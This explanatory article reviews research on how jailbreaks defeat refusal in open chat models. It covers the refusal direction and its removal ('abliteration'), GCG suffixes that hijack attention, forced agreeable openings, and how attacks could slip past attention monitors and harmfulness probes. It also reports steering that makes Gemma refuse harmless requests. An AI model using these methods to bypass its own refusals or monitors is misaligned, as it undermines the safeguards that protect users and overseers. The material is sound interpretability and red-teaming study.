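# Jailbreaks that redirect attention versus jailbreaks that change written content

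## How a language model reads a request and refuses it

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to refuse requests for things like malware or phishing emails, but users keep finding wordings that get an answer anyway. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, disagree about what happens inside the model when a jailbreak works. Some find that it draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. Others find that it changes the information the model carries forward from the prompt. Still others trace its success to a few components that the attack causes to work against refusal, while the model still represents the request as harmful. Telling these accounts apart requires some knowledge of how a model gets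 from a request to a refusal.

### From the prompt to the first word of the reply

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers. Given some text, each one computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have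 added. Whatever a layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) works on each position separately. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

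$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

The attention term includes only positions up to $i$, because a token in these models can't use information from later tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

That final position always holds a template token. Chat software places the user's message inside a fixed format, and the template tokens are the tokens of that format between the message and the reply. In Llama 3 they include a marker that closes the user's turn, the word "assistant" and a blank line. They are the same for every request, but because they come after the message, their residual streams can carry information from it. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token.

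*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much refusal depends on the template tokens in six chat models. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. While a model processed the harmful request, they replaced some of the information its attention used with the matching information from the harmless run, either at the request's own positions or at the template tokens. Replacing it at the template tokens, in only a few attention heads, moved the model's final state a long way towards compliance. In most of the models, the same change at the request's positions did much less, even across many heads. The study measured these effects with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from internal states, rather than by checking full replies. Still, the result suggests that the last position gets much of its evidence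 about the request indirectly, from template tokens that have already absorbed it.

A refusal usually shows in the first words of the reply, such as "Sorry". Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training works largely by making those first few tokens more likely and does little to the rest of the reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens of output. The model conditions every later token on the opening, so a reply that starts as a refusal tends to stay one. This also makes the opening a weak point, because a model that starts without refusing is likely to keep answering.

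### What an attention head reads and what it writes

The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads that run in parallel, each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{head}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The number $A_{ij}$ is an attention weight: the share of the head's reading, at position $i$, that goes to position $j$. The shares at each position sum to one. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is fixed once training ends, and it turns what the head reads at $j$ into what the head writes at $i$. The weights themselves come from a second fixed matrix,

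$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right),$$

where the softmax function turns a row of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Researchers call the part of the head that sets the weights the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") and the part that determines what the head writes the OV circuit (for "output" and "value"). The QK circuit settles where a head reads. The OV circuit settles what comes of the reading.

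Elhage and colleagues describe an attention head's choice of which tokens to read from as "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes it. They worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) uses the same decomposition on two models with billions of parameters, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

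A head's attention weights sum to one, so when it attends more to one part of the prompt, it must attend less to the rest. Any text an attacker adds therefore competes with the request for attention. But a token's effect on refusal also depends on the vector that $W_{OV}$ produces from it. That vector may be large even if the token gets little attention, and a heavily attended token may produce a vector that contains nothing relevant to refusal.

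### The refusal direction

Much of the current research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi and colleagues (2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. According to the team's forum post previewing the work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), they first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular heads and neurons responsible for refusal. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them, so they turned to the residual stream.

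The method is short. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one of the last positions of the prompt, and subtract the averages:

$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}} .$$

This gives one candidate vector for each layer. The team kept the candidate that was best at switching off refusal on a separate set of harmful instructions. That vector is called the refusal direction. Its presence in the residual stream promotes refusal, and removing it prevents refusal.

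Two experiments justify the definition. To remove the direction, the team took every vector in the residual stream, at all layers and all positions, and subtracted whatever part of it lay along $r$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x),$$

with $\hat{r}$ standing for $r$ scaled to length one. They then gave the models the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, a public test set. Left alone, the models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe text. The opposite experiment added $r$ at a single layer while the models processed 128 harmless instructions, and now they refused those. Gemma 7B, asked for a list of five books on machine learning, answered that providing one would be unethical and potentially harmful.

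Editing a model's weights can also make the removal permanent, and hobbyists adopted this method and called it "abliteration". One of the project's supervisors later counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on the sharing site Hugging Face.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent refusal directions, and whole cones of them, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance yield distinct directions, although adding any of them raises refusal in much the same way. The single direction is still a convenient first approximation, and Yin and colleagues use it as one.

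The researchers who found this direction do not claim to know what it represents, which might be refusal, harm, danger or something without a ready name. They also did not know how a model computes it from the text of a request, and this second gap matters most for jailbreaks. Removing the direction deletes content that the model's components have already written, so the experiment shows that refusal depends on written content. It does not show whether an attack moves attention or uses some other means to keep that content from appearing, though in the same paper the researchers traced one suffix attack to individual attention heads.

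### The forms that attacks take

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an attack as a transformation that takes a harmful prompt and returns a different prompt asking for the same thing. A suffix attack leaves the request unchanged and adds optimised text after it, often a string that makes no sense to a human reader. A wrapper attack puts framing before or around the request, such as role-play, fiction or a persuasive pretext. A many-example attack puts invented exchanges before the request, each showing an assistant answering a harmful question. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used twenty such exchanges. Some attacks fit none of these forms. For instance, translating the request into a language that is rare in training data replaces the request's words and may add no other text.

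A different sort of attack forces the opening of the reply. The attacker leaves the prompt alone and writes the first few words of the model's answer, usually an agreeable phrase, which the model then continues. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate threat model because the attacker needs control over text that normally only the model produces. With that control, the attack is very effective. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that it cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, from 100% to 3%. The model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones, so the forced words cannot change what it computed over the prompt. Kwon points out that the internal state at the last prompt token is bit-for-bit identical with and without the attack. The failure must therefore arise as the model processes the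 reply.

Qi and colleagues see a link between this attack and optimised prompts, which can make the model more likely to produce the agreeable opening by itself. If they are right, attacks that look very different may all exploit the same reliance on the first few words of the reply.

### Counting successes

Jailbreaks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with under attack. This rate depends heavily on who or what judges compliance. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. When they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, translation attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of the eight. When a second language model judged whether the reply gave a specific and convincing answer, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. One reason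 is that 31 of the 50 replies they examined from a model called Vicuna merely translated the request back into English.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 harmful requests with no attack, 100 times each. By the stricter standard, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Refusal in this model is probabilistic, so an experiment that samples one reply per prompt will miss some of the failures.

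The choice of judge can affect what research on jailbreak mechanisms explains. Researchers who sort prompts into successes and failures by looking for refusal phrases may count a prompt as a success when the model mistook the request for a translation exercise, and so end up explaining that mistake. Kwon detects refusals by phrase, but also checked the content of the attacked replies and found that 94% of the non-refusals were coherent harmful text.

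Yin and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. From roughly 10,000 attacked prompts, this left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The filter is sensible because a study of how attacks succeed needs successful attacks, but findings from such a small share may not hold for attacks in general. The findings also come from models with openly available weights, because this work requires reading a model's internal vectors.

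### Two places where an attack could act

The head equation makes the disagreement about jailbreaks precise. An attack might redirect attention by changing the weights $A_{ij}$, so that heads attend less to the harmful request or to other tokens that matter for safety, such as the template tokens. Or it might change the written content, meaning the vectors written to the residual stream, in a way that the attention weights alone do not explain.

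Jailbreaks that redirect attention and jailbreaks that change written content can lower a head's output along the refusal direction by the same amount. As a hypothetical example, suppose a head at the last template token gives half its attention to an earlier template token that holds information about the request, and that full attention to this token would write 6 units along the refusal direction. The head then contributes 3 units towards refusal. An attack that cuts the attention share from one half to one tenth reduces the contribution to 0.6 units. An attack that leaves the share at one half but changes the earlier token's vector, so that full attention would write only 1.2 units, also reduces the contribution to 0.6 units. Measuring only the refusal direction at the last position would not distinguish the two attacks.

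Multiple layers make the separation harder still. Within a single head, where it reads and what it writes are independent. But the QK circuit compares residual stream vectors, which contain what earlier heads and MLPs have written. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. A change in what an early layer writes can therefore redirect attention in later layers, and redirected attention in an early layer can change the content in later ones. Researchers therefore have to ask, layer by layer, whether a successful attack changes where heads read or what they write, and which change came first.

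## How redirected attention can be told apart from changed content

For a single attention head, simple algebra splits the effect of an attack into a part that comes from changed attention weights and a part that comes from changed content. Take a head at the last template token, and let

$$c_j = \hat{r}^{\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

be the refusal content of position $j$: the amount the head would write along the refusal direction if it gave that position all its attention. The head's contribution to refusal is the weighted sum $s = \sum_j A_j c_j$. Marking the attacked run with a prime, the change in that contribution is

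$$s' - s = \underbrace{\sum_{j}(A'_j - A_j)\,c_j}_{\text{weight term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}A_j\,(c'_j - c_j)}_{\text{content term}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}(A'_j - A_j)(c'_j - c_j)}_{\text{product}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k}A'_k\,c'_k}_{\text{added tokens}}$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens that both prompts share and $k$ over the tokens that the attack adds. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, derived this split for a head's whole output vector. They were studying how worked examples in a prompt change a model's computation, and wanted to reproduce the effect without the examples. Added tokens need a term of their own because they have no weight or content in the original run to compare with.

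Suppose an attack halves the attention weight on the request from 0.8 to 0.4 and also halves the request's refusal content from 2.0 to 1.0. The contribution, which is weight times content, falls from 1.6 to 0.4, a loss of 1.2. Halving either one alone would reduce the contribution by 0.8, so adding the two separate losses gives 1.6. This sum is 0.4 too high because lost content matters less when the head gives it less weight. The product term, which is easy to overlook, corrects the sum by 0.4 and can't be attributed to either change alone.

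In *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives*, Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) changed where attention heads read and what they read, separately and together, in two small Qwen models doing retrieval and sentiment tasks. They then predicted the effect on the models' answers with and without the product of the two changes. In all six settings, including the product cut the prediction error by more than a factor of nine compared with only adding the separate effects. They did not test jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to any attack that changes both where heads read and what they read.

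### Three attacks with the same effect on refusal

Suppose that without an attack, an attention head gives the request a weight of 0.8 and the request's refusal content is 2.0. The remaining weight goes to neutral tokens that add nothing along the refusal direction, so the head contributes 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 towards refusal. Three hypothetical attacks each reduce this contribution to 0.4.

| Attack | Weight on request | Request's refusal content | Added text | Weight term | Content term | Added-token term |
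|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.0 | none | – | – | – |
| A: diverting | 0.2 | 2.0 | neutral | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B: opposing | 0.5 | 2.0 | weight 0.3, content −2.0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| C: rewriting | 0.8 | 0.5 | neutral | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The diverting attack only draws attention away. The opposing attack draws less attention away, but its own tokens also push against refusal. The rewriting attack leaves attention where it was and changes the content that the head reads there.

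An attention monitor that tracks the share going to the request would read 0.2 for the diverting attack, 0.5 for the opposing attack and 0.8 for the rewriting attack. It would easily catch the diverting attack and might miss the opposing attack if its alarm were set at 0.4. The reading for the rewriting attack would look normal. A probe that reads the refusal direction at the last token would get the same low value for all three. If that value is also typical of harmless requests, the probe would classify all three attacks as harmless. A probe on the request's tokens would still find the full refusal content of 2.0 under the diverting and opposing attacks, but only 0.5 under the rewriting attack. It might still detect some other trace of harm that the rewriting attack had not changed.

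*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests with matched harmless ones, with and without role-play wrappers, in three model families. For requests that a model refused when plain but not when wrapped, the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the later layers kept 0.75 to 0.80 of its usual strength at the request's own tokens. At the template tokens just before the reply, it kept only 0.09 to 0.14. A pure rewriting attack would have weakened the difference at the request too, so diversion or opposition fits better. The measurements don't distinguish between those two, and Chowdhury, Chang and Li say they have not identified the mechanism.

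Telling whether a suffix diverts attention from the request or writes content that opposes refusal requires measuring each token's contribution to the attention head's output. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) compute this contribution as the attention weight multiplied by the vector that the OV circuit produces from the token. They then add up the contributions from the request or the suffix and measure how much of the layer's total attention output each accounts for. A high "dominance score" could come from a large attention weight or from the content of the vector. The score also measures contributions along the direction of the total output rather than the refusal direction, so a suffix with a high score might be writing content that opposes refusal or only drawing attention away from the request.

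### What a suffix cannot change

The rewriting attack works only if the attacker places text before the request or alters the request itself, because the causal mask prevents tokens from using information from later ones. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. Neither attention nor the MLP brings in anything from later positions, so if the states up to position $i$ don't depend on tokens after $i$ when they enter a layer, they don't when they leave it. By induction over the layers, a suffix has no effect on the request's states anywhere in the model.

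*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) treats the same fact as a defect, because the vectors for early words in a passage contain no information about how the passage ends. It proposes entering the passage twice so that the second copy can draw on the first. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, use the fact to simplify their comparison of a jailbreak with the plain request. They ignore the system tokens at the start, whose states are identical in both runs.

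A probe that reads only the request's tokens therefore gives the same result with or without a suffix, provided those tokens are correctly identified. Text placed before the request, such as a role-play introduction or a series of invented exchanges, may change the result.

A suffix can still change the content of the template tokens, because they come after it. Leong and colleagues found that much of the evidence for refusal reaches the last position through those tokens. A suffix can therefore change the content that a head reads from the template while leaving every request token unchanged.

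### Why harmless text also draws attention away

Harmless text competes with the request for attention too. If $k$ request tokens each score $\Delta$ higher than $n$ other tokens, the request's share is

$$\frac{k\,e^{\Delta}}{k\,e^{\Delta} + n}.$$

With ten neutral tokens and a request share of 0.8, the request's part of this sum, $k\,e^{\Delta}$, is 40. Adding 150 neutral tokens raises $n$ to 160 and lowers the share to 40/200, or 0.2, so harmless filler produces exactly the same numbers as the diverting attack.

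*LaPA²* (2025) calls this attention dilution. If all tokens have the same expected score, the share of a fixed passage shrinks in proportion to one over the total length, and the study found that a curve of this form closely fitted the attention it measured as a model's output grew. A head can resist dilution by scoring relevant tokens higher, but, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length. To keep a share of at least $c$, the head in the formula above needs

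$$\Delta \ge \ln\frac{c\,n}{(1-c)\,k},$$

so ten times as many other tokens require an extra 2.3 points of score. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames the same effect for failures to find documents in very long prompts. One of its remedies multiplies all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Distance also affects attention weights in many models, because they encode position with RoPE, which rotates the vectors that the QK circuit compares. A suffix puts more tokens between the request and the last template token, which changes the rotation between their vectors and therefore the weights, even if nothing else changes.

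A fall in attention to the request is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless researchers compare it with the fall caused by ordinary text of the same length. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* includes this control. The researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B three times: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix and nearly disappeared with the adversarial one, so dilution by extra text was not enough to explain the attack. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

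Harmless padding can also weaken probes. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a detector that reads the last token of a prompt by adding harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 100, fell by 1.3 points with 50 added tokens and by 4.8 points with 200.

### How changed content redirects attention

The four-way split treats the weights and the content of one head as given, but both depend on earlier layers. Suppose an early head, after reading the attack tokens, writes a vector $u$ into the last template token. A later head at that position then computes its score for a request token $j$ as

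$$(x_i + u)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + u^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

If the second part lowers the scores of all the request tokens by 2.8 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the request's share of attention falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The change in the later head is pure diversion, but content written in an earlier layer causes it.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) demonstrated this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends at the word "Aunt", which the model normally completes with "Sally". The researchers removed the features that mark "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name, but only where the QK circuits of selected heads read them. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

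When Huang and colleagues reordered prompts, the rotation that encodes position explained essentially all of the change in attention output in the first layer they tested. In the deeper layers 14 and 21, changed content from earlier layers explained more than nine tenths of the change.

An attention score depends on a query, computed at the position that is reading, and a key, computed at the position being read. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports experiments that inserted concepts into models' internal states and then cancelled either the key part or the query part of the resulting change in attention scores. Cancelling the key part altered the attention pattern three to seven times as much as cancelling the query part. A suffix attack can't change the request's keys, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. It can lower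 the request's share of attention only by changing the query at a later position, increasing the distance between that position and the request, or adding competing tokens.

### What each intervention isolates

A correlation between attention and refusal doesn't show which changed first, so researchers intervene in the model's computation. But several of the usual methods change the attention weights and the written content at the same time.

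| Intervention | What the researcher does | What changes in the head | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | Blocks chosen positions from reading chosen earlier ones | Weights and content together | Whether information on that path matters |
| Head ablation | Replaces the head's output with zero or an average | Weights and content together | Whether the head matters |
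| Patching a head's output | Inserts the output from another run | Weights and content together | Whether the head's difference between the runs matters |
| Freezing weights | Inserts the attention weights from another run | Weights only | How much of the effect needs redirected attention |
| Patching queries | Inserts the queries from another run | Weights only | Whether the reading position causes the redirection |
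| Patching keys | Inserts the keys from another run | Weights only | Whether the positions being read cause it |
| Patching values | Inserts the vectors that the OV circuit reads out | Content only | How much of the effect needs changed content |

Attention knockout sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the opposing attack, blocking the last token from reading the attack tokens removes their contribution of −0.6. It also raises the request's weight from 0.5 to 0.71, because the remaining weights must again sum to one, and the head's contribution returns to 1.43. The same block would restore refusal under the diverting attack if the diverted attention had gone to the attack's own text. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the template tokens from reading the suffix defeated nearly all successful attacks. This identifies the path the attack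 depends on but does not separate diversion from opposition. Blocking the last token would do little against the rewriting attack, where the block would have to stop the request's tokens from reading the attack text.

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) show that patching queries, keys and values separately can reveal much more than blocking attention. They gave a vision-language model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. Then they copied queries, keys or values from a run with a different image and question. In one group of heads, copied queries made the model answer for the other question's shape in 81.0% of cases, and copied keys made it use the other image's layout in 83.1%. Copied values left the answer unchanged in 95.4%. In a second group, which carries the result forward, copied values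 alone redirected the answer in 87.5% of cases. Blocking the second group's attention also disrupted the answers, but that result alone could not have shown that these heads matter for the content they carry.

Even these patches isolate a cause only at the heads where researchers apply them. If researchers freeze the attention weights only in a late layer, redirected attention in earlier layers will show up as changed content. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, avoid this by freezing the attention weights in every layer. They study steering, which adds a refusal vector to the model's internal states or subtracts one. At each step of the reply, they run the model once without steering, save its attention weights, and use them in the steered run. Freezing the attention weights weakened steering much less than freezing the values did.

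In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, so patching these can affect the whole group. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) instead patches each head's output, which targets the head more precisely but again mixes attention weights with content. Other heads may also compensate for the change. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many edited heads for the same effect once they froze the attention of all the heads they were not editing.

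The result also depends on the direction of the patch. In the earlier example, where an attack halves both weight and content, inserting the attacked weights into the normal run lowers refusal by 0.8, two thirds of the total loss. Restoring the normal weights in the attacked run recovers only 0.4, or one third. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they patched whole head outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the outputs of three heads with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, while the opposite replacement raised it by only 20.5 points.

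### Comparing prompts of different lengths

Cheng and colleagues could copy attention weights easily because their two runs had the same input. A jailbreak usually has more tokens than the plain request, so its rows of attention weights have more entries, and researchers must decide how to set the extra ones. In the opposing attack, copying the original weights exactly gives 0.8 to the request, 0.2 to the neutral tokens and nothing to the attack tokens. The head's contribution returns to 1.6, so redirected attention seems to explain the whole attack. But this copying also removes the contribution of the attack tokens, whose content caused half the loss. Researchers could instead leave the attack tokens their weight of 0.3 and divide the other 0.7 in the original proportions. The contribution then rises only from 0.4 to 0.52, and redirected attention seems to explain a tenth of the attack.

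Head outputs are easier to copy, because each position has one output vector however long the prompt is. Chowdhury and colleagues patch outputs at the template tokens that open the reply, which are the same in both prompts. For positions inside the message, researchers need a way to match tokens:

- *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models use parts of drug names, keeps only prompts with identical token counts.
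- Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, match spans of text that play the same role in each prompt.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) lines up section markers that both prompts contain and interpolates between them.
- Kumar and Ahuja repeat or skip the plain request's states until there are as many as in the jailbreak. They call the scheme arbitrary, but found that alternatives gave similar results.

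These methods work better on internal states than on attention weights. Repeating a state leaves the other states unchanged, but repeating an attention weight makes its row sum to more than one, and rescaling the row to correct this changes every other weight.

For suffix attacks, a random suffix of the same length is a cleaner comparison. The two prompts line up token by token, and the causal mask ensures that the request's states are identical in both. Researchers can copy the attention weights from the random run into the adversarial run, and any remaining loss of refusal must come from what the adversarial suffix writes, including into the template tokens. Wrapper attacks have no equally clean control, because any text placed before the request, even random text, can change the request's states.

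## The case that attacks redirect attention

On this view, a model refuses because certain attention heads at the template tokens attend to the harmful request and write along the refusal direction. A jailbreak shifts those heads' attention to other tokens. The model still represents the request as harmful at the request's own tokens, but too little of that information reaches the position where the reply begins.

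For suffix attacks, the causal mask gives the view a head start. A suffix leaves the refusal content $c_j$ of each request token $j$ unchanged, so what the request contributes to a head at the last template token can change only by

$$\sum_{j \in \text{request}} (A'_j - A_j)\,c_j ,$$

where nothing varies except the attention weights. If a suffix makes the request contribute less to refusal through some head, that head must be attending less to at least some of the request. The formula leaves out what the suffix and the template tokens contribute, and most of the difficulty in interpreting the experiments comes from there.

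### Heads that turned from the request to the suffix

An early observation of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which compared an adversarial suffix with random ones on Qwen 1.8B. To find out how the adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction, the researchers projected the output of every attention head and MLP onto that direction. They then selected the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful instructions, all between layers 10 and 14.

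With the adversarial suffix, these heads wrote much less along the refusal direction. They normally attended mainly to the instruction, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself far more than a random suffix did.

The researchers did not test whether restoring the original attention weights brought refusal back. They also did not separate the effect of losing the instruction's contribution from the effect of anything the suffix contributed against refusal once the heads attended to it. Projecting a head's output onto the refusal direction also misses effects that pass through later layers. The analysis covers only one suffix and one small model, so it is best taken as the observation that started this line of work.

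### The path from the suffix to the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied many more suffixes. They produced about 1,200 on Gemma2-2B with GCG, a widely used automated attack, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. GCG had fitted each suffix to a single instruction, yet most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The researchers call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality. The suffixes are less varied than their number suggests, because they came from only 300 optimisation runs, and many were taken from intermediate stages of those runs.

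A suffix can affect the reply by several paths. The template tokens can attend to it, and so can the tokens of the reply as the model generates them. When each path was blocked separately in 1,000 successful attacks, blocking the one through the template tokens stopped nearly all the attacks, while blocking any other stopped an attack only occasionally.

This result might arise because the suffix only gets the model to begin with a word like "Sure", without which the model refuses as usual. To check, the researchers repeated the block while forcing the reply to begin with blank space, punctuation, extra template tokens or "Sure" itself, and nearly all the attacks still failed. They then forced a full agreeable opening. Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens still did more damage to the attacks than blocking any other path, and for most suffixes it defeated more than 60%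 of them. The suffixes must therefore do more than produce the agreeable opening that Qi and colleagues emphasise. The template tokens take something from the suffix that still matters after the model has begun to agree.

The reverse experiment used activation patching on 300 pairs of attacks. Each pair contained the same instruction, once with a suffix that failed and once with a suffix that succeeded. The researchers ran the failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although the prompt still contained the failing suffix and the reply tokens could still attend to the request. Also patching the first few reply tokens raised the success rate slightly.

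These two experiments are strong evidence that the attack acts at the handful of template tokens before the reply. They are weaker evidence of how it acts there, because knockout and output patching both change attention weights and written content together. Both experiments would come out the same way whether the suffix only diverted attention or mainly wrote content opposing refusal.

### How far the suffix dominates

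To look inside this path, Ben-Tov and colleagues used their dominance score. The contribution of token $i$ to a layer's attention output at the last template token is

$$Y_i = \sum_h A_i^{(h)}\, W_{OV}^{(h)}\, x_i ,$$

summed over the heads $h$ of the layer. If $Y$ is the layer's total attention output there, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix or the request, is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

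The scores of all the tokens add up to one. A group that lowers the total gets a negative score, so other groups can score above one.

For a request about building a bomb, the researchers compared a GCG suffix with a row of exclamation marks. The GCG suffix dominated the attention output from about layer 15 onwards. The request's share had already begun to fade at around layer 7. They then took 30 harmful instructions and paired them with six kinds of suffix:

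- random words or characters
- irrelevant facts
- requests for a particular style of answer
- forceful demands for a harmless opening, such as a greeting in French
- forceful demands for an agreeable opening, which act as a handwritten jailbreak
- GCG suffixes

Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the other kinds, including the handwritten jailbreak. They also reduced the request's contribution the most. The researchers call this hijacking. Representative suffixes of each kind were close to 20 tokens long, so length does not explain the gap. The irrelevant facts and the French greeting are also useful controls, because we might expect both meaningful text and insistent text to draw attention.

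Even so, dominance depends on the vectors a head writes as well as on its attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a request and a suffix, whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each then has a dominance of 0.5. If the suffix's vector becomes three times as long, the suffix's dominance rises to 0.9 and the request's falls to 0.1, even though the head still divides its attention equally between them.

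The causal mask fixes the request's vectors, so an absolute fall in the request's contribution would have to come from attention. But the dominance score divides by the size of the total output, which grows when the suffix writes a larger vector, so the request's score can fall without any change in attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that they measured how much the suffix contributes and left open which directions it strengthens and what part MLPs might play.

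### Why some suffixes work on many requests

If hijacking helps an attack succeed, suffixes that hijack more strongly should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 350 suffixes. They averaged each suffix's dominance over 30 harmful instructions and compared the result with its universality. At layer 20, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The first and last layers showed no such relationship. A test of 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a correlation of 0.62 at layer 21.

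Both correlations are moderate. The most universal suffixes consistently had very high dominance, which would fit better with high dominance being necessary for broad success than with it being sufficient. The suffixes came from a limited number of optimisation runs, so they may be less independent than the confidence interval assumes.

Suffixes with higher universality still had higher dominance when the comparison included only prompts that the model had refused. This is evidence that high dominance is not just a by-product of success, as it could be if, for instance, a model that is going to comply processes the whole prompt differently. The pattern also appeared when dominance was measured on one randomly chosen instruction. Hijacking strength thus seems to be largely a property of the suffix, regardless of whether a particular request succeeds.

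The researchers also examined attention and written content separately. They first dropped the written vectors and used only the strongest 1% of attention weights from the last template token to the suffix. These weights also correlated with universality, which is the study's most direct evidence for redirected attention. They then measured how much the suffix wrote along a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, and this correlated with universality too. More universal suffixes apparently get more attention and also write more of some particular content, but the correlations cannot show which matters more.

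### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention weights alone and included attacks other than suffixes. For each head in each layer, they added up the attention that the last input token gives to the harmful request. They then divided the total under attack by the total for the request without any attack text:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the attack text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}} .$$

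A rate of 1 means no change, and a rate of 0.5 means the head gives the request half its former share of attention. The experiments used 100 harmful requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For the suffix attack, Hu and colleagues compared the rates at the start and end of optimisation, using suffixes of 60 tokens throughout. On Gemma2-9B, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The rates also fell clearly on the other three models.

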